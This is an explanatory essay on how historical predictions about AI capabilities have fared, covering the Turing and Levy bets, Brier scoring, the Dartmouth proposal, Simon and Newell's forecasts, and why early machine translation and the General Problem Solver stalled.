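# How predictions of what AI can and cannot do have fared, and why promising approaches to AI stalled

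## What does it mean to predict that AI can or cannot do something?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or playing chess. People were predicting what such machines could do before the field had a name. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to converse so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a human after five minutes of questions. A year earlier, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had declared that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse.

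Turing's prediction is a possibility claim, that AI will be able to do some task, with or without a date. Jefferson's is an impossibility claim, that AI cannot do some task, whether ever, by a given method, or within a given period. People have since made many claims of both kinds, many of which can now be judged. Judging them is harder than it looks because the result depends heavily on exactly what each claim ruled out.

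### Approaches and benchmarks

Many of these claims concern a particular approach, or general method of building AI. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the late 1980s, manipulates explicit symbols using rules that people write. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU as an example. Its vocabulary included "red", "block" and "pick up". When a user typed a command to pick up a big red block, SHRDLU parsed the sentence and responded with a suitable action in a small simulated world.

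A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A training procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the connection strengths a little to reduce it, so nobody writes rules for the task. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and his engineer brother, wrote that symbolic AI researchers took problem solving as their model of intelligence and used logic, while neural-network researchers took learning as their model and used statistics.

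A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of the current argument about what AI cannot do is about these systems.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key. It lets them replace a vague claim, such as "AI can't do mathematics", with a claim about how many of the problems a system solves. That result may not carry over to mathematics in general, so anyone who claims it does has to defend that claim separately.

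### Four strengths of impossibility claim

The strongest kind of impossibility claim is that no machine will ever do the task. Jefferson's remark is of this kind, as are the statements Turing collected under the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly or doing something really new. Turing noted that people usually offered no support for these statements. He suspected that they were generalising from a poor sample, the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served one narrow purpose and had very little storage.

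Someone may instead predict that no digital computer will do the task, but that some other device might. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished four types of intelligent activity and argued that significant progress on two of them must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. This is still a sweeping claim, because digital computers are universal. Turing had pointed out that any one of them can imitate any other, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. So if one digital computer cannot do a task with any program, for reasons other than storage and speed, then no digital computer can.

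Claims about an approach are even weaker. Armstrong and colleagues draw one from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 attack on the idea that running a program could amount to understanding. The claim is that researchers in symbolic AI mistook manipulating symbols for understanding, and would not succeed by that route. Someone can believe this and still expect a neural network to succeed next year. Ada Lovelace's 1842 statement that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" is narrower still, since it concerns a single design. Turing listed it among the objections to thinking machines, but agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that it leaves open whether other kinds of machine could think.

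The most modest way to claim that AI cannot do something is to say that it will not do it by a certain date. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in August 1968. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. McCarthy took half of the bet, and their host, Donald Michie, took the other half. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*), but the bet did not cover later years.

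These differences matter because a single demonstration can refute some claims but not others. If a neural network running on an ordinary digital computer does the task, "no machine ever" and "no digital computer" are both false. The demonstration doesn't refute "not by hand-written rules", nor does it refute "not before 1978" if it took place in 1978 or later. A critic can therefore be right that a particular approach won't work but wrong that no machine can do the task, and a verdict that combines the two claims is of little use.

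### What a test can settle

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a single observation can contradict a universal statement, but no number of observations can prove one. The article *Karl Popper* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. It contrasts this with "unicorns exist", which nothing can definitively refute, because failing to find a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none anywhere else.

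"No machine will ever beat the world chess champion" has the same form as the statement about swans. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether it was true. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue refuted it in 1997 by beating the champion, Garry Kasparov. "A machine will one day beat the champion" resembles the statement about unicorns. If Deep Blue and every program since had lost, a believer could still have asked for more time. Delay can make a prediction with no deadline look less and less likely, but it cannot refute it.

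A prediction without a date can be settled only if AI does the thing in question, which proves "some day" right and "never" wrong. A tally of settled undated predictions will therefore always favour the optimists, whether AI progresses slowly or quickly.

A demonstration refutes the claim that AI can never do something only if people accept it as a demonstration. Popper conceded that one can always evade a refutation, for instance by changing a definition ad hoc, but answered that the empirical method consists in excluding such moves. Turing expected this evasion in AI. He wrote that describing the method by which a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things would not make much of an impression, because the method must be mechanical and people think it "really rather base". Jefferson's demand leaves room for a similar evasion, since it required the machine to write its sonnet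 "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A claim with that condition sets no limit on how good the machine's sonnets may get.

A date removes the asymmetry, because either Levy or McCarthy had to be wrong when the ten years ended. The wording still matters. Levy wrote in Creative Computing (1984) that he had asserted no program would win a match against him within ten years. CHESS 4.7 did win one of the six games in 1978, so if the bet had been only that no program would beat him, the two could have argued about who had won. (The program Deep Thought beat Levy in 1989, eleven years after the bet ended.) Levy also shows how easily people slide from a dated claim to an undated one. In 1973, sure of winning his bet, he added that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He won the bet, but Deep Blue later proved the second claim wrong by defeating the world champion.

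A forecast's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it came true. In *A wager on the Turing test*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) published the criteria for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil maintains that a machine will pass the Turing test, a version of Turing's conversation game, by 2029, while Kapor believes that none will.

### Scoring a probability

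Kurzweil and Kapor each took one side of their bet. A forecaster can instead give the event a probability. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters have put the chance that a machine passes under the rules of that bet at 85 per cent (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). Neither outcome would refute this forecast, since it allows for both, but we can score such forecasts by measuring how far each probability was from the outcome and averaging over many questions.

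The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. For the 85 per cent forecast, on this one question:

If a machine passes: (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225

If none passes: (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225

A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and one who announces certainty and is wrong scores 1.

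The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above. In his example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19. That is respectable because it rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart and said 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.42. A simple rule used for comparison in this way is called a baseline. A Brier score is hard to interpret without one, because some sets of questions are much easier than others.

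Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the error achieves this. Suppose someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. They should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what they state, so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q* and rises with the square of the difference between them. Someone who believes 85 per cent but says 100 should expect a worse score, 0.15 instead of 0.1275.

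### Sorting predictions and making them testable

Few famous predictions about AI included a probability, and many didn't include a date. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types. One of their examples involves human-level AI, which here means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

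| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A milestone, with a date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, certain results follow | If human-level AI arrives and copies of it cost little to make and operate, most ordinary workers will lose their jobs |
| Plans | Whoever carries out a given plan will reach the goal | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer |
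| Issues and metastatements | A problem with some or all approaches, or a statement about the whole field | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge |

Most claims that AI cannot do something are issues and metastatements, but Levy's is a timeline. Scenarios and plans can also go untested, since a plan cannot fail if nobody carries it out. The entry about the year 2000 is less precise than Turing's prediction, which was that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A machine could meet that condition and still fail a stricter version of the test.

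Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish six methods of making predictions. A causal model derives the outcome from known mechanisms, as physics does, but outside the hard sciences forecasters seldom understand the mechanisms well enough. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The outside view places something in a group and expects it to develop as the other members did. For example, someone might argue that AI will grow exponentially because it belongs with disk sizes and network capacities, which have done so. This method is weak because people rarely justify the grouping. Philosophical arguments range from bare assertions that AI is impossible to careful accounts of the problems its builders would have to solve. The remaining methods are expert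 judgement and non-expert judgement, which includes the views of eminent physicists and chief executives speaking outside their own fields.

In practice people mix these. Someone may predict that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of performance, and use Moore's law to estimate the year. Extending the trend gives a date only for the hardware. The forecaster is also judging that such hardware would be enough for AI, and the prediction depends on that judgement.

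Some arguments about AI contain no explicit prediction. For these, Armstrong and colleagues recommend finding the most reasonable version that future events could prove false, while taking care not to strengthen or weaken the argument. They recall Schopenhauer's manual of debating tricks, whose first trick is to exaggerate an opponent's claim and narrow one's own.

A clear example of a prediction that excludes almost nothing comes from Bruce Edmonds, who used the "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Although this seems at first to rule out AI entirely, it still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation people will ever encounter.

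The rule works less well on the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement within a formal system that is equivalent to "there is no proof of this statement". His conclusion places no limit on how well a machine might perform, so Armstrong and colleagues extract a prediction from the intuition behind it: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". They acknowledge that this is much weaker than "AI is impossible", and somebody would still have to decide how large a problem counts. They also accept that an author may reject the extracted version. A testable version is probably better than none, but its grade then partly reflects the judgment of whoever extracted it.

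As a safeguard, they judge a prediction by the words its author wrote at the time and ignore later clarifications. Their case studies begin with the proposal that gave the field its name, written for a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College. The others include Dreyfus's paper, Searle's argument and Kurzweil's forecasts.

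## What did the founders of AI expect, and what happened?

### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months in the summer of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these that summer.

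The plan started from the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and colleagues listed seven topics to work on, including language, networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creative thought. They accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

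Four people signed the proposal. John McCarthy, who later bet against David Levy, taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had helped design the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information.

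Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have seemed the most reliable AI forecast available at the time. Some of the signatories had built working machines, so they had direct experience of what computers could and couldn't do. The signatories had divided the problem into parts and already knew about several difficulties, such as how wasteful it is to search through every possible answer. They had also spent years turning complicated problems into simple models and then improving the models. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that the signatories saw intelligence as another such problem, but admit that this reconstruction is partly subjective.

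The forecast was still badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong", and that nobody had yet completed the tasks. Since then language models have learned to converse fluently and to solve many problems once reserved for people. They learned this from data, without anyone first writing the precise description of language that the plan called for.

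The proposal can be read more charitably, since its signatories promised only one significant advance and never defined it. Armstrong and colleagues are judging its larger ambition, and their main complaint is that it expressed so little doubt when there were reasons for doubt even in 1955. The early successes of formal models might have been the easy cases. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

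A reader of Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of the same analysis, suggested comparing the proposal with other ambitious scientific and industrial projects instead of with long-range forecasts. Those projects would be its reference class, the similar past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is. People who plan such projects often adjust their estimates to fit the deadline and budget, and many of the projects fail. On this view, someone who knew nothing about computers could have seen that the summer project was likely to fall short.

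### Why the easy parts were hard

Armstrong and colleagues trace the Dartmouth group's error to informal human concepts. The group understood ideas such as abstraction informally, could capture some of that understanding in a formal model, and seems to have concluded that it could capture the rest. Because the words were familiar, the group did not see how much was left to do.

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) repeats an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. City councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because "they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If the sentence ends "they advocated revolution" instead, "they" means the women. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using what they know about councils and protests. A program that could reliably work out what a pronoun refers to would need a great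 deal of knowledge about social and political life, even though the task sounds small.

A related mistake was to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers of the 1950s already did mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, looked like a smaller step. But high-level reasoning takes far less computation than perception and movement, a pattern later named Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

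Michie, the AI researcher at whose party Levy made his bet, explained why people misjudge which tasks are hard. Amateur chess players know that grandmaster chess is deep because they have tried to play well and failed. Walking around a room and fitting objects together by hand and eye take skill too, but, as Michie wrote, "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks". People don't notice their lifetime of practice, so they assume the tasks are simple because they feel simple.

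Michie compared the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back with a machine that could go to the tobacconist and back. The trip to the tobacconist is much harder. Simple equations describe the spacecraft's world, and programmers could write a routine for every probable situation. But on the trip to the tobacconist, the front door may be open, shut or locked, something may be blocking the stairs, and nobody can list everything else that might happen.

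### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

The best-known dated predictions of the period come from an address that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 and had written with Allen Newell. Both worked on programs that used heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

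1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or else qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

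Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon and Newell gave for their predictions. One program had learned to tell an O from an A. Another, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Others played "a pretty fair game of checkers" or designed small electric motors. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful examples, but made the predictions anyway.

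The reasoning looks like what is now called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the full goal. The phrase appears in a 1982 *Fortune* article quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

None of the four predictions had come true by November 1967, and the one about chess took forty years. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, estimates the value of each position where its search stops, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Simon and Newell hoped that heuristics would let a program examine only a few promising lines, as people do, but Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by brute force, examining enormous numbers of positions. Gobet (2001), in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, recalls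 that Simon was pleased with the result but disappointed with the method.

It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true, because that depends on what "important" and "discover" mean. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. The theorem was new, but people had supplied the statement to be proved, and mathematicians could disagree about its importance. The prediction had clearly come true by 2026, when language models settled several famous open problems. These models learn from data and have little in common with the program that Simon cited in 1957.

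Simon could already point to a little progress on music in 1957. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing counterpoint in the style of Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. The prediction doesn't specify how many critics must agree, or which ones, so nobody can say exactly when it came true. By the 1990s David Cope's program EMI, which recombined patterns from a composer's scores, was writing pieces that some listeners mistook for Bach. On a lenient reading, that probably fulfills the prediction, though decades late.

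The psychology prediction is easy to misjudge because people sometimes quote only part of it. Conversable Economist's version ends at "qualitative statements", which would cover almost any theory in psychology. The longer wording in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon shows that the statements had to be about computer programs. Simon and Newell did build theories of this kind, and Newell was still extending his last one, a system named Soar, in the final decade of his life (National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997)). Most psychologists did not follow them. According to Gobet, Simon regretted in his last years that neural-network models, and then neuroscience, were displacing his approach. Researchers also run neural-network models as programs, so those might count under a generous reading, but most theories in psychology would still not qualify.

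The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's forecasts almost immediately. In his *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he offered a mock "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". The forecasts did prove incorrect, at least for the ten years they covered.

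Simon never conceded that his predictions had failed. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. This is hard to accept, because "within ten years" was part of each prediction. He has a better case against people who thought that machines would never do such things. Computers did eventually become better than the world champion at chess and prove important theorems, which would have surprised someone who had listened only to Jefferson in 1949 more than someone who had listened to Simon.

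### Good's and Minsky's forecasts

Simon and Newell predicted particular achievements. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, and Minsky, made broader forecasts about machine intelligence as a whole. Muehlhauser collected the following:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, if people build one within a century | 1972 to 1989 |
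| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | No fixed date (Minsky died in 2016) |
| 1962 | Good | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science, causing explosive progress | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | By 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s |
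| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Nobody had built one by 2004. His central estimate was 20 years away in 1959, 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970, so by his estimates the goal was no closer in 1970 than in 1959.

Good (1962) saw that the basic abilities of animals might be the hard part of AI, as Moravec's paradox later suggested, but he still expected success by 1978. He argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a small further increase in cost would then produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine and have it design a better one. He put the cost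 at 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good was also right about the approach. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected such a machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, at a time when most AI researchers were writing symbolic programs. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks. But he was wrong by decades about when the approach would work.

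In 1961 Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass people, which is nearly impossible to fault. In 1967 he was much bolder, convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." Thirty years later a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but most intellectual abilities, including ordinary conversation, were still well beyond machines.

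### Quotations that make the optimism look worse

Muehlhauser thinks excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but people often exaggerate how extreme it was. One of his examples is Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Simon went on to write that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon meant anything like human-level AI.

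The context helps Simon less than this suggests. Under comparative advantage, people can go on working even when machines are better at every job, by taking the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest. Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do. His prediction about what they would be able to do still covers "any work", and it was false in 1980. The passage does show that he expected ordinary people to still be working in 1980, which readers would not guess from the famous sentence alone.

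The case for dropping the other quotation is much stronger. In November 1970 *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky had said that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

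The article is unreliable on simpler matters too. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's beliefs in 1970 are less clear. In an interview published in 1997, he recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, and people tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. This uncertainty barely affects the overall verdict, because Minsky wrote the 1967 prediction himself and it failed.

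### What other researchers expected

Minsky and McCarthy did not convince everyone, even at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961 John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and admitted that he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static and relied on machines as they then were. Minsky added that an IBM 704 with more memory might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it, and offered to bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than people do. Pierce replied: "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" (A Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.)

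Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but at the same panel he was cautious. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform each function together and no single component has a simple job. This fairly describes a neural network, although today's networks run as programs on digital computers. In 1963 he wrote that research on simulated nerve nets had a long-range future, but he did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two". He also thought that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable even in hindsight. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the field for more than forty hours at the time, his own views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce than to those of Simon and Minsky.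 He acknowledges that this is a guess, and he made it knowing how things turned out.

It is hard to tell how common such doubts were in the early years, since most AI papers made no forecast and optimists had more reason to publish one. The earliest known survey dates from 1972, when sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a poll that Michie reported the following year. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

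These researchers were not especially optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that their median answer, fifty years, was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. The comparison is rough because respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents also had sixteen years after Dartmouth to become discouraged, so their answers do not show what the field believed in 1957.

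By 1992 it was clear that the 27 per cent were wrong. The median answer implied a date of 2022, but no machine could do the full range of human intellectual work by then, so the people who had answered "more than fifty years" were the most accurate.

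## Why did early machine translation and general problem solving stall?

By the time of the 1972 poll, AI researchers had seen several promising programs fail to lead to more general ones. One of the first was a program that translated Russian.

### Translation by rules

In New York on 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English on an IBM 701. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins used the surviving rules and dictionary entries to reconstruct how the program worked.

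The dictionary had 250 entries, some for whole words and others for stems or endings. Each entry gave at most two English equivalents, with code numbers that determined which of six rules the program applied. One rule swapped two words. Others chose between the two equivalents by checking the code on a neighbouring word or ending. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", so the program checked the ending that followed and printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*. It did not classify words as nouns or verbs, and it checked only adjacent items.

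The translations read well, for example "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" and "The quality of coal is determined by calory content". But Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, had helped choose the sentences. None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Garvin had also fitted some dictionary entries to particular sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could become "appears" or "constitutes", and the code on the name "Vladimir" selected "appears". This gave the correct translation "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but the program would also have printed "appears" for the same verb in a sentence meaning "Vladimir is the director". Hutchins concludes that the program could have handled many more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but that nobody could have extended its treatment of general subjects in this way.

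Leon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown, called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. He said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, but he forecast that electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100. The vocabulary would grow about eightyfold but the number of rules only about seventeenfold, so he was assuming that most new words would follow existing rules.

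The demonstration did attract money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which provided about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. But the enlarged Georgetown group abandoned the 1954 codes after studying them for a few months. The codes recorded what each word needed in the chosen sentences and contained no information about grammar that would help with other sentences. By January 1957, four groups at Georgetown were trying four different methods.

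### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American government agencies funding machine translation research sought advice from a new committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, who had asked Minsky and McCarthy in 1961 how long their bets would take to settle. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966) that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that success was not "in immediate prospect".

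The committee defined machine translation as useful output that no person had edited. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its program's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. The committee also cited tests in which readers did worse with machine translations of Russian documents than with human ones, and the table shows by how much.

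| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by a person | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by a person | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could evidently learn a good deal from the uncorrected translations, but the errors were strange. In an article on space biology, one program turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". A third printed "onion/bow" and left the reader to choose. Each is a possible meaning of the Russian words. Choosing the right one requires some knowledge of what biologists write about, which a rule about adjacent words cannot provide.

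The committee found little need for machine translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translations, while contractors charged $33 for human translations.

The committee printed several sentences from the 1954 system after its recent samples to show how little the early success had meant. It observed that the older sentences were more readable and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison unfair because the 1954 system only had to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the four later programs had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. Two of those programs were also still prototypes. The committee partly recognised the difference, describing the 1954 material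 as "simple, or selected, text". Although the comparison is poor evidence that translation programs had got worse, it strongly suggests that success on sixty chosen sentences had revealed very little about translating ordinary scientific prose.

According to the committee, the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. Hutchins estimates that American machine translation research received closer to $12 million or $13 million, since the total included conferences, work abroad and probably a lot of computer equipment. According to a textbook passage quoted by Muehlhauser, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Hutchins agrees that substantial funding stopped for about twenty years, but describes a more gradual decline. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before the report appeared, and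 Georgetown's had received no money since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a few American projects left, including those at Texas and the CIA.

The committee thought quick success in machine translation very unlikely, and it recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the computer study of language. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, though it was "anybody's guess" when. Both predictions were right. Dostert's five years had ended in 1959 without success, and useful translation of general text was still many years away in 1966. But Hutchins writes that the public and other scientists took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. The later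 success of translation by neural networks showed that this stronger claim was wrong.

### The General Problem Solver

Translation programs lacked the knowledge to choose between meanings, while programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems had too many possibilities to try.

In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length. If a problem allows 20 moves at each step, there are 400 sequences of two steps and 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences of ten. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about 118 days to try all the ten-step sequences. Adding five more steps multiplies the number of sequences by 20^5, or 3.2 million, so the search would take about a million years.

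A computer a thousand times as fast could search only two steps further in the same 118 days. Considering fewer moves helps far more. If a program could reliably narrow the 20 moves to three at each step, there would be about 14 million sequences of fifteen steps, and the original computer could check them in 14 seconds.

Newell, Shaw and Simon looked for a way of narrowing the choice that would work on any subject. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace the idea to Newell and Simon's conclusion, by 1955, that strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that programs could serve as rules relating them. If so, one method might work for logic, puzzles and practical problems alike. In 1957 the three men began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which used a method they called means-ends analysis:

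1. Compare the current situation with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Look in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible now, take it and return to step 1.
4. If it is not possible, make it a new goal to bring about the conditions it needs, and pursue that goal in the same way.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three discs start in a stack on the left-hand peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the right-hand peg, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the start and the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It cannot move until the other two are on the middle peg, so the new goal is to get them there. The medium disc cannot move until the small one is off it, so the program moves the small disc to the right-hand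 peg. It can then move the medium disc to the middle, put the small one on top of it and move the largest disc to the right. The program does the same for the remaining discs and finishes the puzzle in seven moves, without searching through all the possible sequences.

By the late 1960s the General Problem Solver (GPS) could solve eleven kinds of problem, including simple integrals, proofs in logic and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. It used the same procedure on all of them, so its name was partly justified.

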